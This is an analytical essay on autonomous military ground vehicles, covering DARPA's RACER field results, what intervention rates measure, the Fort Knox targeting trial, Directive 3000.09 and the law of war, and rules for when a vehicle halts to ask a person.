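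Ditches are as troublesome for software as for remote drivers. In Han and colleagues' tests, the slope down into a ditch was often hidden from the sensors during the approach. At two ditches it became visible only at the last moment, and the vehicle braked sharply. The expert driver, who knew the ditches, slowed much earlier. Safe speeds for crossing a ditch were around 1 to 3 m/s, compared with 7 to 10 m/s elsewhere. Slowing from 10 to 3 m/s at 4 m/s² takes about 11 m, so the vehicle has to recognise the ditch from at least that far away, plus the distance it travels while processing the data.

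Braking for everything that might be a ditch also wastes time. Han and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one on a 2 km course. The simpler method slowed down unnecessarily for eight ditches and took 6 minutes 1 second. Their own method made no such mistakes and took 5 minutes 28 seconds.

One solution is to predict the ground that the sensors can't see. Meng and colleagues' network has learned what hills and valleys usually look like, so it can estimate the shape of a slope beyond a crest. In one test, the vehicle slowed for a steep descent before it was directly visible. But the network produces only one estimate, with no measure of its reliability. Meng and colleagues warn that it could predict a ramp beyond the edge of a cliff. RoadRunner has a similar weakness. In one example, it underestimated a slope when the sensors could see only the bottom.

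Newer work tries to account for several possible shapes of the ground. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) describes a planner that fits a surface to the lidar points and treats the surface as highly uncertain wherever its shape could change without fitting the points any worse. The planner then considers how far the vehicle could tilt on the most likely surface and on other plausible ones.

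Another way to build in caution is to judge ground by its worst outcomes. Frey and colleagues use conditional value at risk, the average of only the worst outcomes. Suppose a dark band in the grass has a 90% chance of being a shadow and a 10% chance of being a ditch. A planner that goes by the most likely answer drives on at full speed. One that goes by the worst tenth of outcomes treats the band as a ditch, and one that goes by the worst fifth treats it as halfway between a shadow and a ditch. Somebody has to choose that fraction too, and it can affect the vehicle's behaviour as much as any written rule about when to be careful.

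*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) uses a learned model to predict where the vehicle will go and how far off that prediction might be. The vehicle adapts its speed to the result, without separate settings for each type of ground. In one test it covered about 3.3 km at an average of 6.2 m/s (22 km/h). However, high uncertainty alone does not slow the vehicle down. The planner penalises hitting obstacles, so when the vehicle went into a slide with nothing in the way, it kept applying a lot of throttle. That is reasonable on an empty test range, but an army that wants its vehicles to slow down whenever it is unclear what lies ahead, perhaps because someone may be lying in the grass, would have to add a rule for that.

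The 2025 safety monitor is one such rule. It runs alongside the planner and slows the vehicle to 2 m/s when it detects hazardous ground ahead. If the planner finds a new path, the vehicle returns to normal speed after ten safe updates. Otherwise it stops at the last point the monitor has checked. In a simulated area 100 m square, the vehicle entered hazardous ground 12 times without the monitor, but the monitor prevented this when the safety margin was large enough. The simulation was small, and the monitor can respond only to hazards the sensors detect.

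DARPA considers this combination of prediction and caution RACER's most significant accomplishment. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) compares it to driving on a country road. Drivers do not brake at the top of every hill, because the road usually continues on the other side, but they slow down when they see traffic cones. The comparison is less reassuring at a front line, where shelling or digging may have changed the ground behind the hill since the software's training data was collected.

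### The RACER experiments

RACER aimed to make driving software fast enough that only the sensors, the vehicle's mechanics and safety would limit the vehicle's speed. An early benchmark was the M1 Abrams tank, which Young estimates averages about 28 km/h across mixed terrain. Three teams, from the University of Washington, JPL and Carnegie Mellon University, began work in late 2021. All three used the same type of vehicle so that differences in performance would come from the software. The Carnegie Mellon team, which included the University of Rochester, worked with an off-road racing team to train its system, according to NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022).

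DARPA tested the results in eight field experiments:

| Experiment | Place | Self-driven runs | Top speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (spring 2022) | Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert | Over 40, about 3 km each | Just under 32 km/h | Not stated |
| 2 (September 2022) | Camp Roberts, California | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| 3 (March 2023) | Fort Irwin | Over 55, about 6 to 18 km each | About 40 km/h | 16 km/h |
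| 4 (late 2023) | Army training areas in Texas | Over 30, about 5 to 16 km each | 48 km/h | Not stated |
| 5 to 8 (from 2024) | Last one at Fort Irwin | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In the first RACER experiment, the main difficulty was recognising and avoiding obstacles at higher speeds, according to DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The second added steeper hills, slippery surfaces and ditches, which made it harder to keep the vehicle under control.

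The third was the first with nobody on board, and a safety operator followed in another vehicle. Joint Forces (2023), which carried DARPA's announcement, reports 246 miles (396 km) in 24.6 hours on the courses. The average speed was therefore 10 miles an hour, or 16 km/h, well below the top speed of 40 km/h. That average is nearly twice the 9 km/h of earlier software but less than 60% of Young's figure for the tank. The difference between top and average speed matters for planning because a 12 km supply run takes 18 minutes at 40 km/h and 45 minutes at 16 km/h. The announcement's range of run lengths can also mislead. If the 246 miles cover the 55 or so driverless runs, the average run was about 7 km, close to the bottom of the range.

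The fourth experiment was the most realistic in one respect, because the teams had never worked in the area or received sensor data from it. They got no practice before the official courses began and could adapt their software only on site, in the time available. The unfamiliar ground matters because learned systems often do worse in new places, and Frey and colleagues had shown RoadRunner working only within one ecological region. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 150 miles (240 km) of driving with no one in the vehicles, over ground with thick vegetation, hidden ditches and creek crossings. It describes the results at night as equivalent but gives no separate figures.

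A 12-ton tracked vehicle, about the size of a light armoured vehicle, joined the programme at the same time. It drove more than 30 miles (48 km) in Texas, but in a route-following mode used to test its basic controls, which is easier than choosing a path through bushes and ditches.

By this stage only the Washington and JPL teams remained. DARPA wanted them to drive faster on average and with fewer interventions, and it announced in 2023 that speeds had to reach twice the first phase's targets. Its announcements don't include figures for the targets or the intervention rates. They also lack intervention counts for the first, third and fourth experiments, although DARPA reported in the third announcement that the teams had reduced their interaction with the vehicles.

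The results of the last four experiments are hard to find, if DARPA published them at all. In May 2025, DARPA's podcast page *Racing at the edge* (2025) listed unusual situations that the programme was still trying to solve. In January 2026, DARPA announced that RACER was ending and said that the vehicles had crossed complex terrain "without human intervention" in tests the previous autumn, and that soldiers had used them in exercises. It gave no speeds, distances or number of attempts. The public record therefore doesn't show whether RACER met its second-phase goals.

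### What an intervention rate measures

The intervention rate is the number of times a person has to step in per kilometre or per hour of self-driving. It is probably the most useful single figure for deciding how much driving to hand over, but it depends heavily on what counts as stepping in.

Han and colleagues count an intervention when the safety operator has to make a manual manoeuvre, such as a sudden stop or swerve, because the software made a poor or dangerous decision. A broader definition covers any moment when a person takes over, corrects or restarts the vehicle. Suppose, on a 12 km run, the safety operator brakes for a wire fence, someone gives the vehicle a new waypoint after it halts at a stream, and a technician restarts a frozen computer. The narrow definition gives one intervention in 12 km, and the broad one gives three, or one every 4 km.

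The frozen computer matters as much as the fence to the platoon waiting for supplies. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself at 6 to 10 m/s, reports that reliability in the field also depended on cooling, safety hardware and ease of repair. A rate that counts only bad driving decisions leaves out these factors. It also leaves out needless caution, such as the eight unnecessary slowdowns for ditches, because nobody had to intervene.

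Conditions can change the rate just as much. Han and colleagues' method needed one intervention in about 7 km over three courses. Meng and colleagues, from the same university and with the same type of vehicle, needed two in 1.1 km, about 13 times as many per kilometre, but their vehicle was driving through deep snow. Its wheels slipped, which threw off its estimate of its own position and smeared the map. Both studies recorded far too few interventions to establish a reliable rate.

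Results also depend on what information testers give the software beforehand. Meng and colleagues had marked a nearby fence on the vehicle's map as a keep-out zone, which removed one way the run could fail. Young mentions a similar problem in RACER, whose software had no category for barbed wire. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) reports a test that gave the software much more help. A full-size vehicle drove itself over rough ground at 5 m/s, with the terrain and obstacles already on its map and satellite positioning accurate to about 4 cm. This is a fair test of steering and stability, but not of obstacle detection. RACER was stricter, since its teams never received data from the actual test courses.

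The safety crew also affects the intervention rate. A nervous operator will step in when the software might have coped, which raises the rate. Someone in a chase vehicle cannot feel the wheels slip and may step in later than someone on board, or not at all. Han and colleagues' single intervention came on a steep climb. Their software limited the speed to keep the wheels on the ground at the crest, and the vehicle began to stall. The operator took over to protect the transmission belt, but an observer 100 m behind might have let the vehicle stall.

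Crews can also lower the intervention rate by limiting speed. Han and colleagues capped the vehicle at 5 m/s in their separate ditch tests, and the uncertainty-based system of 2026 drove with a speed limiter that probably switched on and off during the run. A team can also gain speed by accepting more interventions. With no ditch protection, the Washington vehicle finished the 2 km course in 5 minutes 26 seconds, two seconds faster than with Han and colleagues' method, but it needed an intervention. Han and colleagues' headline result, a run up to 22% faster than the simpler method, comes from the 3 km course. On the 2 km course driven in reverse, their method was 13 seconds slower and needed the only intervention.

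An intervention rate therefore means little without the vehicle's speed, and a rate per kilometre can hide how often the operator has to respond. One intervention every 10 km is one an hour for a vehicle averaging 10 km/h, but one every 15 minutes at 40 km/h.

Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the results. DARPA ran the RACER experiments and announced the results, and it used its closing announcement to invite private investors to back the technology. There it named two companies that grew out of the programme, Field AI from the JPL research and Overland AI from the Washington research. Byron Boots, who co-founded Overland AI in 2022, co-wrote both Washington papers. The papers disclose more than the announcements, including failures and limitations, but the developers still chose the courses and did the counting.

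In 2023, Boots gave his team's RACER system a fairly modest rating, describing it as a prototype at technology readiness level 5 to 6 on a scale that goes up to 9 (U.S. Army, *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy*, 2026). Those levels mean roughly that a prototype has worked in realistic conditions but not yet in regular service.

On a real mission there is no safety operator in a chase vehicle. Some events that would have been interventions on a test range become stops while the vehicle waits for help over a radio link, and others become collisions or rollovers. To judge which outcome is likely, a buyer needs the record of each intervention, including what the vehicle was about to do when the person stepped in. The intervention rate alone is not enough, because a vehicle that stalls on a hill once every 10 km may be good enough for carrying water, while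 one that drives off a bank that often is not.

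## Keeping the decision to use force apart from movement

In October 2026, DARPA tested four self-driving vehicles from the RACER programme at Fort Knox, an Army base in Kentucky. The vehicles searched a training range for a simulated enemy, while a human operator kept the engagement decision, meaning the decision to use a weapon against a particular target. The main distinction in American policy is also between movement and the use of force. This does not necessarily mean that an army can automate as much of the driving as it likes, as long as a person decides whether to fire.

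### The Fort Knox trial

US European Command requested the trial, held on 15 October, to find out whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes one vehicle climbing a hill and scanning the ground while the other three waited behind. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped abruptly. Two of the others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards (270 m) away.

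商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the operator began with satellite imagery of the simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. The lead vehicle carried a drone that could either inspect a target or deliver a munition. DARPA's own post on the trial, which Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes, is firm that the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". Put together, the accounts give this division of labour:

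| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Investigate the threat in the satellite imagery | Operator |
| Choose the path up the hill | Software |
| Flag an object as a possible target | Software |
| Halt on the hill | Software |
| Bring two more vehicles forward | Unclear |
| Launch the explosive drone, if wanted | Operator |
| Fire the simulated rocket | Operator |

None of the accounts makes clear whether the operator or the software decided to bring the two supporting vehicles forward. According to 商傳媒, Jason Gregory of DARPA described all the movement as autonomous, but that could mean only that software did the driving. If the operator ordered the vehicles up, a person chose to commit more of the force to that hill. If the software moved them unprompted, the operator had three vehicles near a suspected enemy before making any decision about them.

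The trial is weak evidence for anything beyond the basic idea. DARPA both ran and described it, and the enemy was simulated. The accounts omit the number of false alarms and missed targets, how long the operator took to decide, and what the operator could see at the time. DARPA planned further tests for December to collect soldiers' opinions of the system.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and the current one in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the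 operator and time the shot.

Driving plays no part in these definitions. A robot whose gun picks its own targets is an autonomous weapon system, even if a soldier steers it by joystick. If it fires only at a target its operator has chosen, it is semi-autonomous, even when it drives itself for 50 km. The Fort Knox team was semi-autonomous by the same test.

Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used. It doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot, though people often read it that way. Where a mobile weapon is used depends on where it has driven, so the American reading doesn't completely separate force from movement.

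The directive also requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

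Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some defensive systems that an operator supervises. Since 2023, the exempt defensive systems have included those that protect uncrewed vehicles by engaging objects such as incoming drones. A robot could therefore carry an automatic anti-drone gun without senior review, as long as an operator supervised the gun and it could not select people as targets. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide projects through the process. Breaking Defense found that the revision put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

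The directive excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and unarmed platforms. A supply UGV is an unarmed platform, so the directive does not limit how it drives, even through a crowd. Other safety rules and the law of war still apply to it.

The exclusion produces odd results for modular vehicles like those at Fort Knox, which can carry sensors or weapons. On a plain reading, the directive applies to such a vehicle when soldiers fit a launcher and stops applying when they remove it, although the driving software stays the same. A scout vehicle with only a camera stays outside the directive even if it finds targets for artillery. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would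 bring in the targeting software on an unarmed scout, but probably not the route planner, which helps determine what the scout finds.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so anyone writing rules for an armed vehicle should check which text applies before relying on the definitions above.

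A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the danger that a hurried rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy could pose to American and allied troops. Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline. For ground vehicles, less testing may be as serious as a weaker rule on human judgement, because an operator who approves every shot still relies on the software to find the right object and display it correctly.

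Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework. It points out that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and questions whether the categories are fine-grained enough for new platforms that use AI in new ways. Fort Knox is a fair example, because the directive would put it in the same category as a missile that homes in on a target its operator picked out unaided, even though software proposed the target at Fort Knox.

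In Congress, a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon has meanwhile begun to organise for wider use of these systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in early October and that deadlines followed two months later.

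### Britain, the Red Cross and the UN talks

British policy is about as permissive as American policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation. A British commander could therefore meet the standard for an armed vehicle largely by deciding in advance where it may go and for how long.

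The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants much stricter rules. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and on any that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only with limits on the types of target, where and for how long the weapons operate, and the situations in which they are used, such as only where there are no civilians. A person would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

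The ICRC is concerned with weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention, which would exclude the Fort Knox team as DARPA describes it. But several of the ICRC's proposed limits would restrict movement. A gun on a fixed mount stays in the area its commander has assessed, but on a self-driving vehicle moving at 20 km/h it can be 5 km away in 15 minutes, among people the commander may know nothing about. Limiting the area where a mobile weapon can be used therefore means limiting where its navigation software can drive it.

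Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes in a primer. The main talks on these weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

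The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a binding text. There is more support for action at the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted in December 2024 to hold further consultations and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The source for the position after the review conference is its final document, since the experts' drafts were never binding. Those drafts dealt with weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, and did not cover the movement of unarmed vehicles.

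### Why armies draw the line at firing

There are good reasons to separate the decision to fire from the control of movement. Firing at a target is a distinct event, so an army can record who approved it, when, and what was on the screen. After a rocket strike, an investigator can ask the person who approved it why they did so. Steering involves far too many small corrections for any officer to answer for each one.

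Keeping the decision to use force apart from movement also leaves operators free to study a possible target, which the soldiers at Fort Bliss could not have done properly while driving. An operator who had to approve every turn might get into the habit of pressing "approve".

Engineers can also build the separation into the vehicle. If the driving computer has no connection to the firing circuit, a fault in the navigation software can send the vehicle into a ditch but can't fire the weapon. An inspector can check for such a connection much more easily than whether a learned driving system is suitably cautious.

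These arguments support keeping a person in charge of firing, but they don't establish that the driving can be left to the vehicle. That would also require movement to have little effect on the choice the person faces.

### What movement settles before anyone fires

The vehicle's position determines what the operator can see. If its camera has a 55-degree view and the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, a person half a metre across takes up about 4 pixels at 270 m, the range at Fort Knox, and about 20 pixels at 50 m. With 4 pixels, nobody can tell a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a spade. A zoom lens with a tenth of the field of view gives 37 pixels at 270 m, but it can't show a family sheltering behind the wall next to the target. Software that picks a stopping place because the ground is firm may leave the operator unable to see something that would have changed the decision to use force.

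Movement also affects how long the operator has to decide. A vehicle that first detects a target at 270 m and keeps going at 20 km/h reaches it in 49 seconds. If the operator spends 30 of those seconds studying the picture, the vehicle is about 100 m from the target when they decide. An enemy at that distance has probably noticed the vehicle, and the operator may have to choose between firing and losing it.

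Losing a robot is often acceptable, but it is harder to accept if people are relying on it. At Fort Knox all four vehicles were uncrewed, so the operator could have declined to fire and let the enemy destroy them. If the two supporting vehicles had carried soldiers, the same advance would have put them at risk, and declining to fire could have led to their deaths. An attack the operator was free to reject would have become the defence of their own side. The operator would still have decided whether to fire, but whoever sent the soldiers forward would have made it very hard to decide against it.

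Movement sometimes determines whether there is any contact with the enemy. The Army wants its robots to meet the enemy before its soldiers do, an aim Judson (2023) quotes in *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* as "We should never again trade blood for first contact." Making first contact is a tactical choice with large consequences, and a vehicle can do it by driving over a crest. Software can also be built to avoid contact. Johns Hopkins APL's *Advanced Intelligence for Autonomous Tactical Behaviors* describes a demonstration in which a team of robots had to reach a location without opposing forces detecting them, starting with only limited information about the area. Planning software that can keep a vehicle hidden already sets how much risk of a fight to accept on each stretch of ground.

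An unarmed vehicle can also cause a fight. Near a ceasefire line, soldiers on the other side may be unable to tell that an approaching robot is carrying water. If they shoot at it and its owners shoot back, a path decision has led to an exchange of fire without a prior engagement decision.

Movement and the use of force cannot be fully separated when the vehicle is itself the weapon. When a ground robot carries an explosive charge to its target, the drive there is part of the attack, even though its operator can still choose the target and have a final say before the charge goes off. Approval to move and approval to use force therefore have to address many of the same questions.

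### Halting on detection and drawing limits in advance

Defenders of the separation can reply that the vehicle need not keep driving. The lead vehicle at Fort Knox stopped when it detected something, which preserves the operator's time to decide. At 20 km/h, with a 0.3 s reaction and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle needs less than 6 m to stop. If it detects a target at 270 m and halts, it stays about 264 m away however long the operator studies the picture, unless the enemy moves.

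Halting does less to solve the problem of being seen. A vehicle with a clear view of an enemy is usually visible to that enemy too, and stopping makes it an easier target. Backing out of sight along its own tracks would often be safer than staying in view, since the vehicle has just driven over that ground. The operator could then study recorded images or send up a drone for another angle.

How often a vehicle halts also depends on its detector's accuracy. Suppose a vehicle passes 50 objects on a patrol, two of which are enemy vehicles. A sensitive detector that flags 90% of enemy vehicles and 10% of other objects will stop it 6.6 times on average, and only 27% of those stops will be for an enemy. If each stop lasts a minute, the patrol will take nearly 7 minutes longer.

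A commander who finds that too slow might ask for a less sensitive setting. If the detector catches 60% of the real targets and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the vehicle stops only about twice per patrol, and more than half of the stops are for an enemy. But it also drives past 40% of the enemy vehicles without telling anyone, instead of 10%. (These figures are invented, but any detector involves a similar trade-off.) A technician could make that change as a routine adjustment, but the person responsible for the mission should approve it because it alters how often the force runs into the enemy unexpectedly.

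The other reply is to set control measures, which are limits drawn on the map before a mission, such as a route, a boundary, a no-go area or a line to halt at. Suppose the commander at Fort Knox had drawn a line 400 m short of the suspected target and required approval to cross it. The software could have chosen every turn up to that line, and a person would have decided whether to go close enough to start a fight. A second rule could have kept the supporting vehicles where they were until the operator called them forward.

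This is a strong reply, because it puts a person in charge of the consequences of movement without making them steer. It also fits the British view that setting limits in advance can count as human involvement. Its weakness is that people draw the line using what they know beforehand. If the enemy has moved 600 m closer since the satellite passed over, the vehicle will meet them well before the line. Halting on detection helps in some of these cases, and the line helps in some cases where the detector misses the enemy, so a vehicle likely to meet an enemy needs both. Other events that should bring in a person, such as a blocked route, need separate rules.

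With these limits in place, an army can reasonably leave the choice of path to software and keep the engagement decision for a person. But approaching a suspected enemy, crossing into an area where contact is likely and bringing up supporting forces all shape the engagement decision, so a person should authorise these movements, either at the time or through limits set for that mission. Most of a 12 km supply run involves none of them, and the case for leaving the driving to software is much stronger there.

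### Legal duties that come with driving

The law of war applies to military movements as well as attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, has detailed rules for attacks, which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary. For instance, those who plan an attack must verify the target and call the attack off if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian property in all military operations. Under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, "military operations" include the movements of armed forces with a view to combat. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty of constant care as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified it.

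The rule doesn't set a speed limit for villages, but the stopping formula can be used to estimate one. If people may step out from behind walls 10 m ahead, the limit for software is about 28 km/h, the same as for a ditch at that distance. An army that let its vehicles drive through at 40 km/h to save a minute would need a good military reason. It would also need to know that the software recognises people, including children and people lying down, because a terrain network trained on grass and rock may not.

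Driving software that correctly treats tall grass as passable could run over someone lying hidden in it. That person may be wounded, and the First Geneva Convention requires armies to respect and protect wounded soldiers, including the enemy's. Running over a wounded soldier by accident is not automatically a violation, but a commander who knew that wounded soldiers were in the field and sent the vehicle through anyway would be in a much worse legal position.

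Stopping can also raise legal problems. The protocol requires each side, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. A UGV loaded with ammunition is a military objective, which the enemy may lawfully attack. If its software stops it wherever a fault occurs, the vehicle may sit outside a clinic for an hour. A no-halt area around the clinic would deal with this, provided the vehicle could still stop to avoid hitting someone.

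Route-planning software creates a less obvious risk of breaching the protocol's ban on using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military operations. If the software learns from past missions which roads drones attack least, it may send ammunition along roads full of civilian cars because the cars keep attackers away. The software doesn't intend to use anyone as a shield, but an officer who notices the pattern, understands the reason for it and keeps using the routes would find it harder to deny that intent.

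A wrong turn can also break the law when no civilians are nearby. Under the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a country at war may not move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across neutral territory. A supply convoy whose software can detour up to 1 km around an obstacle could cross a neutral border, so its map has to mark the border as a no-go line.

All of these duties fall on people, mostly those whose work is done before the vehicle moves: the commander who approves the mission, the planner who draws the limits and whoever sets the speed for built-up areas. The duties apply to unarmed vehicles, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. An army that records only its engagement decisions may have no record of who allowed a loaded truck to drive through a market at 40 km/h.

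## Choosing which events must bring in a person

Most of a 12 km supply run is ordinary driving that software can do without anyone's approval. The army still has to decide which events should make the vehicle stop and wait for a person. Difficult driving can't be the only trigger, because some serious events register on the sensors as easy driving. Decision points fall into three kinds, according to why they need a person: competence, consequence and authority.

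### Three kinds of decision point

A competence decision point arises when the vehicle is stuck, lost or unable to choose a route. The fallen tree on the supply run creates one if the planner cannot find an acceptable path between the ditch and the soft ground. A person may spot a way through or decide to send the vehicle back. Better software should make these events rarer.

A consequence decision point arises where a mistake would be very serious, however easy the driving. Examples are people nearby, suspected mines, a weak bridge and friendly troops. Terrain software could rate an old timber bridge the best ground on the route because it is flat, dry and clear of obstacles, but a loaded vehicle could still fall through it. The bridge therefore has to trigger a halt, however highly the software rates it. The operator may see no more than the sensors detect, since a buried mine doesn't show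 on a video screen, but may know that engineers checked the track that morning, or be able to ask them.

An authority decision point arises when the vehicle would leave its assigned area, change its goal or cross a line the commander drew. It has to stop even if it is certain to arrive safely, because the choice belongs to someone else. Approving weapon use is also an authority decision, with its own rules. The operator may not have the authority either. If the only way round the tree runs through a neighbouring company's area, the request has to go to a commander who can clear it with that company. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, the commander sets a risk threshold in advance and has to approve a detour when the UGV exceeds it. Such a threshold works only if the software estimates risk well, whereas enforcing a line on the map requires only the vehicle's position.

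An event can be of more than one kind. Driving through a field to get round the tree may also take the vehicle out of its area or over mines. An operator who clicks on a path through the field answers only the competence question, so the software should still check the path against the map before following it.

### Settling decisions before departure

Control measures let people make many of these decisions while the vehicle is still under cover and waiting costs little. For the supply run, they might look like this:

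| Event | Kind | Settled before departure by | If it comes up anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree blocks the track | Competence | A second approved route | Operator picks a path |
| Bridge of unknown strength | Consequence | An engineer's check, or a route that avoids it | Vehicle halts short of the bridge |
| People on a village street | Consequence | A no-go area or a low speed limit | Vehicle slows or halts, and operator decides |
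| Detour outside the assigned area | Authority | A wider area, agreed with neighbouring units | Commander decides |

If a commander approves both the farm tracks and the road in advance, the vehicle can turn back and take the road without asking when a tree blocks the tracks. A vehicle whose position estimate may be off by 50 m should halt 50 m short of any boundary it is not authorized to cross.

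Planners should also list the actions that need no permission. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Humans and Autonomy*, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe a "contract" that the operator sets before a mission, specifying when the software's decision takes precedence and when the operator's does. They would let software avoid a collision without waiting for approval, and let people take back control in an emergency, for instance to avoid killing their own troops. A vehicle should therefore brake for a child at once and ask afterwards whether to continue.

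### When asking is worth the wait

That leaves events where the vehicle could reasonably either go on or ask. A simple rule is to ask when the expected harm that human judgement avoids exceeds the cost of waiting:

(p_v − p_h) × H > W

Here p_v is the vehicle's chance of making the wrong decision, p_h is the person's, H is the harm from a wrong decision and W is the harm from waiting. H and W must be in the same units. Suppose one unit is a minute of lost time, the vehicle is wrong 5% of the time, a person is wrong 2% of the time, and getting an answer takes 4 minutes.

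| Cost of an error | Expected cost if the vehicle decides | Expected cost if a person decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Go on |
| 1,000 units | 50 | 20 + 4 = 24 | Stop and ask |

Getting bogged down for an hour and 40 minutes might count as 100 units of harm. Asking a person avoids 3 units of expected harm but causes 4, so the vehicle should go on. Rolling into the ditch and losing the load might count as 1,000 units. In that case asking avoids 30 units of expected harm, so the vehicle should stop and ask. Asking breaks even when the error would do 4 / 0.03, or about 133, units of harm.

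The answer also depends on how good the person's judgement is. If a poor picture raises the person's error rate to 4%, the break-even point triples to 400 units. At 5%, the person is no better than the software, so asking only wastes time.

A realistic wait for a person's help may range from seconds to many minutes. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a field trial in which robots were making progress again 11 to 14 s after an alert, on average. Guiding a vehicle can take longer. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports an online test in which people used clicks to guide a road vehicle through a situation, which took an average of 77 s with one interface and 65 s with another. A commander who has to consult another unit may need many minutes.

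The vehicle can keep driving for at least part of that time. If it sends its request 200 m before a bridge marked on the map, it will take 72 s to reach the bridge at 10 km/h, and the answer may arrive before it gets there.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on the vehicle's error rate, which the software may estimate badly. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance of error on each of 200 occasions and is wrong on 40 of them. The real rate is 20%, so even when an error does only 100 units of harm, asking a person would avoid 18 units and add only 4. Relying on the 5% estimate, the vehicle would have driven on every time. The estimate is likely to be worst for hazards the software was never trained to recognise, such as the barbed wire that RACER's software had no category for. Better arithmetic won't correct the estimate for those hazards, which is another reason to tie consequence decision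 points to places and objects.

Harm to bystanders should not be traded against lost equipment either. Suppose someone is standing beside a narrow track. The software has a 0.1% chance of injuring them, careful guidance by a person would cut that to 0.04%, and the army values the injury at 10,000 units. Asking for guidance avoids 6 units of expected harm, so the vehicle should ask if the expected loss from waiting is 4 units. If the enemy is watching the track and that loss is 44 units, the vehicle drives past without asking under the same rule. The bystander, who never agreed to this trade, gets less protection because the army's cargo is in danger.

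A better method is to set a ceiling on the risk to bystanders first, and apply the rule only to choices that stay under it. This won't resolve every case, such as when the vehicle is carrying a badly wounded soldier and waiting may also be fatal. A commander can decide in advance what to do in such cases, or an operator can decide at the time, but neither should leave the decision to a number an engineer chose during tuning.

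The third weakness is that a halted vehicle can be a target. Suppose the vehicle and its load are worth 1,000 units, and each minute of standing in the open adds a 1% chance that a drone destroys them. Four minutes add about 40 units of expected loss to the 4 for lost time. The total is more than the 30 units asking saves when an error means a loss of 1,000, so going on becomes the better choice. At these values, waiting is better only if the answer comes within about 2.7 minutes.

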